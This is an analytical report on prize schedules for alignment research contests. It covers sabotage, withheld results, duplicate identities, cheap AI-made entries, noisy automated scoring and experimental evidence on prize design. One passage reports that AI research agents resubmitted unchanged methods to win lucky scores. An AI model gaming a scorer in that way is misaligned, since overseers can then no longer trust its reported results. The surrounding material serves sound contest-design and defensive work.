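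Racing also lowers the quality of the work. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein compare proteins that looked very likely to attract citations with ones that did not. The promising proteins were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished their structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups with less interest in publishing first, which suggests that competition is at least part of the cause. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

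They also ran an experiment on 309 structural biologists. Those told to imagine that a rival was very probably working on the same project said they would take 11 months to finish it, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer quality checks.

These results apply most directly to a prize for the first team to reach a target. A contest with a deadline removes the reason to rush, but it does not encourage entrants to share anything before then.

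### What rivalry could do to alignment research

None of this evidence comes from an alignment contest, so it does not show whether entrants to one have ever withheld results or harmed a rival. What follows is a prediction based on the theory and on evidence from other fields.

Negative results are probably the easiest to withhold. Suppose ten teams enter a contest and are all drawn to the same approach, which takes 40 hours to try and does not work. If the first team to fail says so at once, it can save the other nine up to 360 hours in total. But it also gives every rival a 40-hour advantage, so a team that wants to win says nothing. Hill and Stein mention the same problem in science generally, where undisclosed dead ends lead to duplicated work. Nobody outside the contest sees the loss, because the final entries describe only what worked.

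Secrecy may only delay the release of useful tools, such as software for inspecting a model's internal workings. In a three-month contest, the delay is at most about three months if teams publish once the contest ends. A funder can reduce the delay by running shorter contests, though these attract less ambitious work. If the funder announces a second round with the same target, teams may keep their tools private for longer.

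Hostile criticism of a rival's proposal is harder to classify. It lowers the rival's chance of winning, but if it is correct, it also stops the funder from backing a bad plan. Chowdhury and Gürtler similarly note that politicians who expose an opponent's lies harm the opponent but help voters. Criticism is harmful when it is wrong but sounds convincing to a hurried judge. Banning criticism of other entries would prevent this, but would also silence some of the people best able to find real mistakes.

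### What the remedies cost

A funder can pay for intermediate results on condition that the team publishes them, as the Netflix Prize did for film-recommendation software. How much it has to pay depends on how the main prize is divided. In the two-person example, under the single prize, the person who built the 30-hour tool loses $3,000 by sharing it but already gets a benefit worth $2,000, so the funder has to add a little over $1,000. Under the 70/30 split, the funder doesn't have to add anything. The drawbacks of these payments are that the funder will also pay for results that people would have published anyway, and rivals may copy the leader's published work.

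Separate prizes for tools reward people for helping competitors, particularly if the amount depends on how many other entrants use the tool. Suppose ten teams would each work 200 hours for a $100,000 purse, and their effort is proportional to its size. Moving $10,000 to a tool prize would reduce work on the main problem by 200 hours in total. One tool that saves each of the nine other teams 30 hours would more than make up for this, saving 270 hours. If the prize attracts only tools that nobody uses, no time is saved to offset the lost 200 hours.

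Prizes for critiques can go to people who have not entered the main contest and so gain nothing if an entrant loses. The judges have to decide whether each critique is right, which may take as long as judging the proposal. Authors also need time to reply, or wrong objections will go unanswered.

Teams that merge have no reason to hide things from each other. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Brown and Chiang in which sabotage falls when rivals can form coalitions, and disappears if everyone joins the same one. But a coalition of everyone also ends the competition. A partial merger can make sabotage among the remaining teams worse. In the simple model with sabotage four times as costly as effort, going from three equal leading teams to two raises the share of work that sabotage destroys from 12.5% to 25%. The funder also loses an independent attempt at the problem when teams merge.

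Blind judging, in which the judges do not know who wrote an entry, makes personal attacks less useful and protects newcomers. Reputation affects how scientists give credit. Hill and Stein found that a well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. But judges in a small field will recognise many entries anyway, and when they don't, they can't use a team's track record to judge whether its plan is feasible. Blind judging also conflicts with early publication, since a team that has shared its draft is no longer anonymous. A funder may have to choose between the two, and early publication seems more valuable for research that others can build on.

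Penalties work only against harm that someone can detect. If a team is caught damaging a rival's data, the funder can disqualify it and pass the prize down the ranking, which gives the other teams a further reason to behave. Penalties don't stop teams from keeping quiet about dead ends, because no one can detect the omission.

Paying a fixed sum to every team that meets a published standard removes the rivalry, because one team's success doesn't reduce another's chance of being paid. The funder has to be able to write the standard and accept an uncertain bill. At $10,000 each, five successful teams cost $50,000 and thirty cost $300,000. If the funder limits the bill by paying only the first ten, teams near the cut-off again gain from holding one another back.

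## How cheap AI-made entries and duplicate identities exploit each schedule

The models described so far assume that an entry takes somebody's time and that each entrant is one person. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, undermine the first assumption and make the second easier to break. Someone with enough agents can produce a hundred entries in a weekend and submit each under a different name.

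AI agents can already do some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested them on mitigating ten failures that public benchmarks measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, sent the result to a separate program for scoring, and tried again.

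For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage because the people could not test or revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it.

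For a funder, the costs matter more than whether the match was fair. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200, and five agents working 6.4 hours each cost about $130 in total, not counting the processors.

In the earlier model of research as repeated attempts, ten entrants competing for a single $100,000 prize make 90 attempts in total if each attempt costs $1,000. If an attempt costs $10, they make 9,000. Entrants who can't tell which of their attempts is best will submit all of them if the rules allow it. Judging those 9,000 entries would cost $2.7 million if one judge spent three hours on each at $100 an hour.

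Research funders are already receiving many more applications. Valvassori Bolgè reports that applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose by 60% in a year. AI is a plausible cause, though not the only possible one. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) explains that people with too many ideas to read fall back on quick rules that favour familiar ones, and that fluent AI writing earns high scores whatever the quality of the idea. A surge in entries therefore does the most harm to unusual proposals, which the prize was supposed to find.

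The agents succeeded only because they had benchmarks to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is hard to check, AI-made work could look compelling and still contain critical errors that nobody notices. A funder who pays for open-ended proposals may therefore receive many convincing entries and have no easy way to find the sound ones.

### One person under several names

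Suppose ten equally skilled people enter a contest, and one submits the same entry under several names. If the judges rank entries exactly by quality, the copies finish next to each other. If the ranking is random, each copy gives that person another chance to win.

| Expected winnings of the person with several names | One name | Two names | Five names |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prize of $100,000, exact ranking | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
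| $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000, exact ranking | $10,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Five prizes of $20,000, exact ranking | $10,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Any of these schedules, ranking by luck | $10,000 | $18,200 | $35,700 |

If judges rank entries without error, an entrant gains nothing from submitting duplicates under a single prize but gains a great deal under a flat schedule. A single prize protects less against duplicates as judging gets noisier, and judging of safety proposals is very noisy.

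A flat schedule can also pay for the same idea several times even when nobody cheats. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Ten honest entrants who run similar agents may well submit versions of the same method.

### Four tricks and five payment rules

*Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) uses the term "open frontier challenge" for a contest in which anyone may build on the best entry so far. The sponsor posts a problem and an automatic scorer, and any person or AI agent can submit under any name. When an entry beats the best score, the sponsor publishes it at once as the new baseline. Nobody judges what an entry is worth or whose work it used. This arrangement prevents much of the secrecy that rank prizes encourage, but it makes copying very easy.

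In the example, Carol raises the best score from 0 to 4, and Alice then raises it from 4 to 14 in two steps of 5 points each. The table shows what four tricks achieve under five payment rules. The first three rules are winner-take-all, tiered, and flat, where the flat rule splits $600 equally among everyone who added at least 3 points.

| Trick | One prize of $1,000 | Prizes of $600 and $400 | $600 shared equally | $100 a point plus $50 a step | $100 a point |
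|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival copies Alice's entry and adds 0.01 points | Alice loses $1,000 | No effect on Alice | No effect on Alice | No effect on Alice | No effect on Alice |
| Alice submits her two steps under two names | No gain | Alice gains $400 | Alice gains $100 | No gain | No gain |
| Alice cuts one step in two | No gain | No gain | No gain | Alice gains $50 | No gain |
| Someone resubmits a useless change until a noisy score accepts it | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays | No profit on average, given a fee and fresh scoring |

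Under the tiered schedule, Alice can use a second name to take the $400 that Carol would have won. Under the flat schedule, Alice and Carol would get $300 each, but a second name gives Alice two of three shares, or $400. A single prize resists duplicate identities, but it is the only schedule under which someone who copies another entry can take all the money, so it is a poor choice for a contest that publishes the leading entry while people can still submit.

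The last column shows the rule that Zanolini and Le recommend, which Abernethy and Frongillo had proposed in 2011 for machine-learning contests. The sponsor pays entrants for the progress that each accepted step adds. Carol earns $400 for her 4 points and Alice earns $1,000 for her 10. The copier earns $1 for adding 0.01 points, and Alice keeps her $1,000.

The price per point need not be constant. The sponsor fixes a price curve Φ in advance and pays Φ(b) − Φ(a) for raising the score from a to b. If someone stops at c on the way, the two payments add up to

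[Φ(c) − Φ(a)] + [Φ(b) − Φ(c)] = Φ(b) − Φ(a),

so cutting the step in two changes nothing, and neither does using a second name. Zanolini and Le prove that when scores are exact, no other rule based only on a step's starting and final scores resists both splitting and merging. If the sponsor paid the square of each gain, for example, one step of 10 points would earn $100 and ten steps of 1 point would earn $10 in total. Entrants would then hold back their progress until they could submit it all at once.

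The sponsor must set the price per point before knowing how much progress people will make. At $100 a point, the sponsor would pay Carol and Alice $1,400 in total, more than under any of the three prize schedules. A sponsor with only $1,000 could set a target of 20 points and pay $50 a point, which can never exceed the budget. Carol and Alice would then receive $700 in total, leaving $300 unspent.

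The shape of the curve also determines who gets the money. Zanolini and Le applied the rule to 91 recorded improvements in a public contest to train a small language model faster. The first ten improvements would get 85% of the budget at a fixed price per second saved, but 43% at a fixed price for each 1% reduction in time.

### Replaying a $20,000 contest

Zanolini and Le also replayed the record of a 2026 contest to speed up a method of protecting Bitcoin from quantum computers. Its sponsors offered $20,000, split between prizes for the top three entrants in each of two periods and a $6,000 pool for everyone who improved the best score by at least 3%. The replay covers one of the contest's two tracks, in which 27 people, 24 of them eligible for money, made 44 improvements.

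The winner of the second period would have received $6,000 in first prize money. Submitting the same improvements under two names would have won this person both first and second prize, worth $9,600 together. The most that anyone could have gained from extra names was $4,167, using three names and the shared pool. Two people could also have gained $3,286 between them by pretending to be one. Nobody is known to have done any of this. In the real ranking, which combined both tracks, the winner described here came second.

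Paying per step at a single price would have removed all these gains and spread the money more widely, with the three best-paid people receiving 48% instead of 67%. Someone who copied the final best entry and added the smallest improvement on record would have received $2.48, instead of the full $20,000 under winner-take-all.

Paying per step underpays people whose work makes later progress possible. Suppose one change adds 1 point and lets three later changes add 4 points each instead of 1. At $100 a point, its author earns $100, although 9 of the 12 later points depend on it. The sponsor could also pay people whom later entrants name as a source, but then entrants would name their own second accounts. Zanolini and Le prove that if the sponsor cannot tell honest credit from fake credit, the reward for being named cannot safely exceed the cost of lying.

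Another way to measure an early contribution is to remove it and score what remains. Zanolini and Le tried this with 24 pairs of computer-checked proofs, and the later proof failed without the earlier one in every case. They leave the problem open. A separate, human-judged prize for useful tools still seems the best way to reward such work.

### When the score is partly luck

When scores are noisy, any submission can win money by chance. Zanolini and Le trained a small language model 20 times after a change that only renamed a variable, and a test with one run for each version accepted the change as an improvement 8 times. At $100 per unit of their score, a sponsor would have paid $8,480 for no improvement. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a sponsor who pays for real improvements and never takes money back must also pay something, on average, for useless changes, because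 a lucky useless change can produce any score that a real improvement can.

Their remedy is to charge a fee for each submission and to calculate the payment from fresh runs, not the ones that decided acceptance. The fee should at least equal the average amount a useless submission would earn by luck. In their simulated contest, the test accepts a useless change about 16% of the time, and an accepted one then earns about $389 on average from luck in the fresh runs, so the fee is about $62.

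In a simulation with a $20,000 budget, one participant submitted 100 copies of the current best entry. The participant received $16,707 when the same runs decided both acceptance and payment, and $6,172 when payment used fresh runs. Adding the fee reduced the profit to about zero. Under rank prizes, the participant still made between about $5,700 and $13,800 with the same fee.

Honest entrants also pay the fee. In the simulation, each paid about $124 for two submissions and earned about $1,005. The method assumes that whoever runs the tests is honest and that no entry is noisier than the sponsor planned for. Entrants write the code, so they can make it noisier. When the useless changes were twice as noisy as planned, the participant made about $10,000 despite the fee.

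The total payout has no cap either. In 35% to 42% of the simulated contests, the sponsor owed more than it had. The rule therefore suits a funder with a fixed budget only if scores are exact or nearly so, or if the funder keeps a substantial reserve. None of the five public challenges that Zanolini and Le examined pays this way, so the rule's effect on real entrants is unknown.

### Original work and routine work

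Even without copying anyone, an entrant can raise their score in ways that are useless to the funder. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models entrants who divide their time between two kinds of effort. Creative effort, such as designing a new method, is worth more when an able person does it. Mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings for a standard method, works equally well for everyone, and AI makes it more productive. The sponsor wants creative effort but sees only the score.

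Suppose b hours of routine work add 20√b points, so each hour adds less than the one before. An hour of original work adds 2 points for a less able entrant and 4 for a more able one. Each entrant does routine work until another hour of it would add less than an hour of original work. The less able entrant switches to original work after 25 hours and the more able one after about 6.

The less able entrant does no original work if the prize justifies only 20 hours of work, but does 35 hours of it if the prize justifies 60. Steeper prizes reduce gaming in the model because people work longer and run out of easy routine gains. But if AI doubles the value of routine work, the less able entrant no longer switches to original work within 60 hours. If AI quadruples it, neither entrant does, so both get the same score and the scores don't show who is abler.

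Qiu and colleagues conclude that sponsors should offer larger and more steeply graded prizes as AI improves. They call one schedule steeper than another only if every gap between neighbouring places is at least as large. In their example, prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are steeper than prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3, but the two schedules cost 13 and 18 in total. If two different schedules cost the same and pay nothing for last place, neither can be steeper in this sense. For example, a single prize of $100,000 has a larger gap at the top than the 60/30/10 split, but no gap between second and third place.

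The theorem supports paying nothing for last place, or spending more to widen the gaps between prizes, but it doesn't show that one prize causes less gaming than three with the same total. Concentrating a fixed budget would probably get more original work from the strongest entrants and less from those in the middle.

The evidence from real contests is also indirect. Qiu and colleagues collected nearly 1,500 scripts that entrants made public from 28 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and used a language model to count the creative and mechanistic techniques in each. The average script had about 13 mechanistic techniques and one creative one. Within a given contest, expert coders used 0.41 more creative techniques than other entrants and about the same number of mechanistic ones.

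This fits the assumption that abler people do more original work. It does not test the effect of prizes, because it compares people rather than prize schedules. The contests ran from 2010 to 2021, before generative AI was widespread. In addition, a stronger model confirmed only 63% of the techniques that the first model had classified as creative.

The model's assumption that original work needs human expertise is doubtful for some alignment problems. Chen and colleagues gave their agents researchers' ideas to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. If this holds more widely, a contest on a measurable failure may mostly reward whoever can afford the most computing power.

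Flat prizes can attract people who would stay out of a steep contest, and so can Valvassori Bolgè's lottery among everyone who meets a standard, but one person can exploit either by entering under several names. In the earlier example of ten $10,000 prizes for fifty qualifiers, a person who qualifies under ten names can expect about $16,900 instead of $2,000. If an AI agent can produce an acceptable entry in an hour, the lottery mostly rewards people for inventing names. Flat prizes are therefore sensible only if the funder can limit each person to one entry.

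### Paying finalists when judges cannot read everything

A funder can reduce the number of entries it has to read by admitting only some registrants to the main contest. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the shortlist introduced earlier, which admits only the most able registrants, but has the sponsor publish the ability of the most able registrant left out. With linear costs, a single prize then maximizes both total effort and the quality of the best entry, whatever the number of finalists.

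The next table applies their results to a single $100,000 prize with very many registrants. Values are measured in dollars' worth of work by the ablest possible person. With m finalists, the best entry is worth m/(2m − 1) of the prize.

| Finalists | Total effort | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100,000 | $67,000 |
| 3 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $53,000 |
| Everyone | $100,000 | $50,000 |

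A shortlist doesn't change total effort, because finalists know they face strong rivals and work harder, which exactly makes up for the lost effort of the people left out. A sponsor who wants the best entry should admit only two people, which improves the best entry by a third. If the sponsor admits at least four people, sharing the prize reduces total effort by as little as it did without a shortlist.

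The earlier paper by Liu and colleagues recommends equal prizes for all finalists except the last, to maximize total effort. In its model, the sponsor does not publish the cut-off, so finalists of different ability draw different conclusions about their rivals, and their behaviour is much harder to predict.

The equal-prize result is open to doubt because the earlier paper finds that total effort grows in proportion to the number of registrants, even though the purse and the highest possible ability stay fixed. Finalists can always do nothing, so in equilibrium their combined costs cannot exceed the purse on average, and total effort cannot keep growing. Liu and colleagues write in the later paper that earlier shortlist models, including their own, often don't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Their newer advice, a single prize with a published cut-off, is safer.

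A contest limited to two finalists still depends on the sponsor's ability to judge people before they do the work. In simulations where random error made up 40% of each ability score, two finalists still produced a better top entry than an open contest. But AI can write an impressive application for anybody, so a record of past work is probably a better guide. One person using two names could also take both places and win the prize for almost no work. Even if the finalists are two different people, sabotage is most tempting when each has only one rival.

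If the funder has to choose finalists from their entries, De Freitas and colleagues suggest combining AI ratings with past expert ratings to decide which entries people should read carefully. They also suggest putting all entries into a common format and hiding entrants' names. But an AI system that learns from a panel's past choices will also learn the panel's biases. AI models are still poor judges of safety proposals, so a funder should use such ratings to remove clearly poor entries and not to pick the last two.

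### Which defences each schedule needs

Tiered schedules, flat schedules, lotteries and shortlists all need identity checks. A single prize needs them mainly when judging is noisy, and payment per step doesn't need them if scores are exact. A funder that only wants to stop people from winning twice can check just the winners after judging, which is much cheaper than checking thousands of entrants. The Muse Spark Open Kernel Challenge, which offers $100,000 in ten ranked prizes for faster AI software, allows one account per person, but such a rule doesn't stop people from entering under a friend's name.

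Held-out tests, which entrants cannot see in advance, matter most for a single prize because the whole budget depends on one score. If errors follow a bell curve, the luckiest of 100 useless entries will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above its true quality. Retesting the leaders on new data removes this advantage on average. The kernel challenge retests its top 25 entries at least three times.

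Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by AI agents. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no other kind of cheating did. People can also search for easy test cases. In a contest that Zanolini and Le describe, 19 of 400 accepted entries had changed only a number that selected the test cases. The sponsor could have prevented this by drawing the cases after submission.

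Submission fees and caps keep the number of entries manageable. In the example with 9,000 attempts at $10 each, a $90 fee per attempt would reduce the number to 900. A cap of one entry per person would reduce it to ten entries and leave entrants to choose their best work. The cap depends on identity checks, whereas the fee works however many names people use. But a fee discourages entrants with little money, especially under a single prize that few of them expect to win. The funder could refund the fee for every entry the judges consider serious.

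Written explanations help when somebody can compare them with the work. Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw its result, and a second AI system rejected the method if its code didn't match the description. These rules stopped agents from inventing a justification afterwards. A research plan has no code to check against the explanation, and AI can write a fluent explanation for a bad plan as easily as for a good one.

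Judges can question entrants in person, but interviewing everyone takes too long. If a funder interviews two finalists for every prize, at three judge-hours each, a single prize takes six judge-hours, three tiered prizes take 18 and ten flat prizes take 60.

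## What experiments comparing prize schedules found

To test the models' predictions about how people respond to prizes, experimenters can randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task and the same purse, but divide the purse differently in each. Most such experiments use puzzles or short creative tasks, and the one closest to research lasted one weekend.

### Dropouts and overworkers

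In Moldovanu and Sela's model, effort rises smoothly with ability. Müller and Schotter tested this kind of model in the laboratory in *Workaholics and dropouts in optimal organizations* (2010). Total effort was about what the theory predicts, but less able people did little or nothing, while more able people worked harder than predicted.

Müller and Schotter attribute this split to loss aversion. Under the formula given earlier, a chance P of winning is worth P² times the prize to a person with an average dislike of losses. If the prize is $100,000, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to someone who doesn't mind risk or losses. Under the formula, it is worth about $200 to someone whose chance is 10%, since 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021, and about $1,600 to someone whose chance is 80%. Loss aversion could therefore leave the outsider with little reason to work and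 give the favourite more reason than the standard model predicts.

This matters little to a funder who wants the best entry, because the people most likely to produce it are working hardest. But a funder who wants test cases from fifty people should expect fewer contributors than the standard model predicts.

### Mazes, and knowing where you stand

Freeman and Gelber (2010), in *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, asked 468 people in groups of six to solve paper mazes. In the first 15-minute round, everyone earned 20 cents a maze. In the second, also 15 minutes, each group had $30 in prizes. In some groups each person received $5 regardless of results, in some the top scorer received all $30, and in some the top five scorers received $15, $7, $5, $2 and $1. Half the groups saw everyone's first-round scores before the second round began.

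The next table shows how many more mazes people solved in the second round than in the first. The stronger and weaker halves are each group's top three and bottom three in the first round.

| Average gain in mazes solved | $5 each | Five declining prizes | One prize of $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores known, stronger half | 3.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Scores known, weaker half | 2.4 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Scores unknown, stronger half | −0.3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
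| Scores unknown, weaker half | 1.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

When people in the weaker half knew the scores, they worked no harder for a single prize than for a guaranteed $5. They worked much harder when there were five prizes, while the stronger half worked about as hard under either schedule. When people did not know the scores, which is closer to what Moldovanu and Sela assume, the two schedules did equally well.

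Among people who knew the scores, five prizes raised performance by an average of 1.8 mazes more than one prize did, or about 11% of the single-prize average. The evidence is only moderate, since a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Comparing only second-round scores, 18.6 mazes against 16.1, exaggerates the effect because the people with five prizes had already done slightly better in the first round.

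Freeman and Gelber also found that the best score in each group was highest with five prizes, although by a smaller margin. This is some evidence against the theory, which predicts that a single prize is usually best when only the best entry matters. But a strong solver has little opportunity to get far ahead in 15 minutes, and would have much more in a research contest.

The groups that knew the scores are probably the better guide to alignment contests, especially those with a public leaderboard, because alignment is a small field in which many entrants know who the strong competitors are. With a single prize, seeing the scores made almost no difference on average, because the stronger half solved about one more maze each and the weaker half about one fewer. With five prizes, seeing the scores raised the average from 16.4 mazes to 18.6. A funder who plans to publish scores during a contest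 therefore has a reason to offer several declining prizes.

The experiment also measured cheating, which Freeman and Gelber had not planned to study. Some people skipped a maze or crossed a wall and still counted the maze as solved. Among people who knew the scores, false claims averaged 0.18 per person with equal pay, 0.46 with a single prize and 0.51 with five prizes. The total was highest with five prizes because more people had something to gain. In the stronger half, however, people made nearly six times as many false claims with a single prize as with equal pay, and about three and a half times as many with five prizes. False claims amounted to less than 3% of the mazes solved, but the prizes were also small.

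People who received $5 regardless of performance still improved by 2.9 mazes when they knew the scores, but by only 0.4 when they did not. Pride or curiosity seems to have provided some of the motivation that theorists attribute to money. Alignment researchers who care about the cause may likewise work for reasons that no prize schedule affects. Funders would be rash to rely on this for long, though, because a month of unpaid work is usually not fun in the way that fifteen minutes of puzzles is.

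### Shares in proportion to results

A funder can also pay entrants in proportion to their results. If three entrants score 50, 30 and 20 points, they receive $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000 of a $100,000 purse. A tiered schedule would pay them by rank alone, however large or small the gaps between their scores.

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, compared proportional shares with a single prize of the same total value. Proportional shares drew more entrants and more total achievement because they discouraged weaker people less, while stronger people performed about as well under either rule. This fits the earlier argument that a single prize keeps people out of a contest, and it suggests that a funder can bring them in without making the best entrants perform worse.

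The advantage is not general. In a later experiment, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, found that a single prize drew more effort than proportional shares. A simple model shows how either result is possible. Suppose two risk-neutral people with linear costs know each other's ability, and the weaker one is x times as able as the stronger. If the better result always wins, the standard solutions for total effort, as a fraction of the purse, are

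single prize: x(1 + x)/2, proportional shares: x/(1 + x).

If two people are equally able, $100,000 in prize money draws $100,000 worth of work as a single prize and $50,000 worth as shares. If one is a quarter as able as the other, the single prize draws about $15,600 worth and shares draw about $20,000. Shares draw more work whenever the weaker person is less than about 0.41 times as able as the stronger. They are therefore better suited to an open call that attracts people of very unequal ability than to a contest among established groups.

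Proportional shares need a score with a meaningful zero. If three programs are 90%, 91% and 92% accurate, dividing the money by accuracy pays them almost the same, even if the last percentage point took most of the work. Dividing it by improvement over an existing method would reward that work better. Judges' marks for a safety proposal have no natural zero, so proportional shares make little sense there. They also reward people for entering under false names. Someone with 50 of the 100 points awarded would collect $50,000 of a $100,000 fund, but by submitting the same result again under a second name, they would have 100 of 150 points and collect $66,700.

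### One prize or ten for a weekend's invention

*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) reports the experiment closest to alignment research. Graff Zivin and Lyons ran a software contest with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher Scientific, a large life-sciences company. The contest was open to the office's staff, to employees of other technology firms in the region, and to local science and engineering students. Entrants had 54 hours, from Friday evening to Sunday midnight, to design software that would give small clinics and laboratories in Mexico access to medical equipment they could not afford alone.

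Of the 184 people who signed up, 93 entered alone and 91 entered in 39 teams. Graff Zivin and Lyons randomly assigned these 132 individuals and teams to two contests, each with $15,000 in prizes, about 79% of a Mexican software developer's annual income. One contest paid everything to the winner. The other paid $6,000, $3,000, $1,500 and $900 to the first four and $600 to each of the next six. This schedule was tiered for the first four places and flat for the rest, although summaries of the study often describe it only as ten people sharing the money.

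Six experts judged the entries without knowing which contest each came from, and three experts read each entry. They gave equal weight to novelty, functionality, ease of use, range of uses and how well the entry addressed the problem. Graff Zivin and Lyons turned the scores into ranks, where a higher number is better.

| Outcome | One prize | Ten prizes | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
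|---|---|---|---|
| Share of entrants who submitted something | 33% | 30% | 71% |
| Average overall rank | 2.74 | 2.43 | 23% |
| Average novelty rank | 3.21 | 2.61 | 4% |

Entries competing for the single prize were almost 25% more novel by this measure. The schedules made no clear difference on the other four criteria. They also did not affect how many people submitted an entry, which is some evidence against the fear that a single prize makes most people give up.

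A single prize can encourage novelty because it pays nothing for finishing below first. Suppose a conventional design is sure to finish between fifth and tenth, while an unusual one has a 10% chance of coming first and otherwise finishes outside the top ten. Both earn $600 on average under the ten-prize schedule, but under the single prize the unusual design earns $1,500 on average and the conventional one earns nothing. The same incentive applied in the earlier example of ten people choosing among three approaches.

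Graff Zivin and Lyons could not confirm that this was the reason. If risk-taking explains the result, less risk-averse people should respond more strongly to the single prize. The single prize raised novelty by about 25% among less risk-averse participants and 22% among more risk-averse ones, but the experiment was too small to distinguish these two effects.

The size of the novelty effect is also uncertain. The estimate comes from 42 entries, 22 for the single prize and 20 for the ten prizes, and the data are compatible with an effect close to zero or about twice as large as the one measured. When researchers test five criteria, one will sometimes show a difference by chance, but this is less of a worry here because novelty was the only criterion on which Graff Zivin and Lyons had predicted an effect.

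The more serious limitation for a funder is that novelty is only part of what makes research good. The judges gave top marks to ideas so unlike existing products that probably nobody else had thought of them. An alignment proposal could meet that standard and still be useless. The averages also don't show whether the best entry was better under a single prize, which is what matters to a funder who will use only one entry. The study therefore supports a single prize more strongly for a funder who lacks new ideas and can test them later than for one who needs one reliable method.

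The ten-prize schedule was unusually generous. Half of the 20 entries won something, so a competent, conventional entry had a good chance of a prize. In a contest with fifty serious entries and a 60/30/10 split, the tenth-place entry would win nothing, so entrants would have much less reason to choose conventional ideas. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether such a split would reduce novelty.

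It also didn't test how the schedule affects who enters, because people enrolled and formed teams before they learned how the money would be divided. Most people in both contests said afterwards that they preferred several prizes, including the winner of the $15,000, who answered before hearing the result. Funders normally have to announce the schedule in advance, so a single prize might deter some of these people from entering. They had risked only a weekend, and the earlier certainty equivalents suggest that many more would stay out if the work took three months.

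Teams were about 50% more likely to submit something when competing for the single prize, while individuals were slightly less likely to. With only 39 teams, this difference could easily be luck. If it is real, one explanation is that teams had a wider range of skills and so a better chance of finishing something ambitious. The same would be true of an alignment group that combines theorists and engineers.

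These judges also had a written scale for novelty, which counted for a fifth of the total score, whereas a panel of alignment researchers may not have one. A single prize encourages unusual work only if entrants trust the judges to recognise it.

The result might also be different today because of AI. In 2021, building a working prototype took most of the weekend. Entrants who can now leave that to an AI agent have more time for an unusual idea, but they may instead accept the first design the agent suggests, and many agents suggest the same one.

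### More ideas or better ones

An experiment with smaller prizes reached a similar result on novelty and did measure participation. In *The Creativity Contest*, Bol, LaViers and Sandvik asked online workers to invent attention checks, which are survey questions that catch people who answer without reading. They offered either one $100 prize or ten $10 prizes. Workers knew the schedule before deciding whether to take part.

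Ten prizes brought in more people and more ideas per person, but the ideas were on average about 8% less novel and less creative, and no more or less useful. Weaker people joining would lower the average even if nobody changed how they worked. But Bol and colleagues found that average effort fell, so people competing for ten small prizes seem to have tried less hard as well.

Getting more ideas may produce a better best idea even if the average quality is lower. If quality follows a bell curve, doubling the number of ideas from 100 to 200 raises the expected quality of the best one by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Ten prizes would then be expected to produce a better best idea if they doubled the number of ideas and lowered the average by less than that. An 8% fall in the average score could be more or less than a quarter of a standard deviation, so it doesn't show whether the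 best idea would be better or worse.

Bol and colleagues had expected the number of prizes to matter because the judging was subjective. Runners can estimate their times before a race, so they know whether a second or third prize is within reach. People who can't predict the judges' taste may find it easier to imagine finishing in the top ten than coming first. Alignment proposals are hard to judge, so extra prizes might raise participation there too. However, a $10 prize for a few minutes' thought is poor evidence of how many people would spend a summer on a proposal.

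The experiment also varied who judged the ideas. People submitted more ideas when fellow workers judged them, but these were less useful and less creative than the ideas they wrote for managers who run surveys. When rating creativity, the managers gave usefulness between 2.7 and 4.2 times as much weight as the workers did, and entrants apparently anticipated this. A funder who wants alignment methods that engineers will adopt should therefore consider putting some of those engineers on the panel and announcing it beforehand.

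### When the contest runs again

Funders often run a prize more than once, and the schedule that works better in the first contest may work worse in the second. Hofstetter and colleagues (2017) invited one group of innovators to two successive contests. Half competed for a single prize and half for the same total split among the top twenty. The single prize produced significantly better ideas in the first contest, as in the experiments on novelty, but the group with several prizes did better in the second. Half of the group with several prizes returned for the second contest, compared with 37% of the group with one prize.

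This result is a strong reason for caution about single prizes in alignment. The field is small, so a funder who disappoints most of its strong researchers one year can't replace them the next. Funders who run annual prizes have to plan for this, though a funder running one contest on a well-defined problem can ignore the second round. Small payments to good runners-up might keep people coming back while taking little money from the first prize. The experiment compared one prize with twenty, so it doesn't show how small those payments could be.

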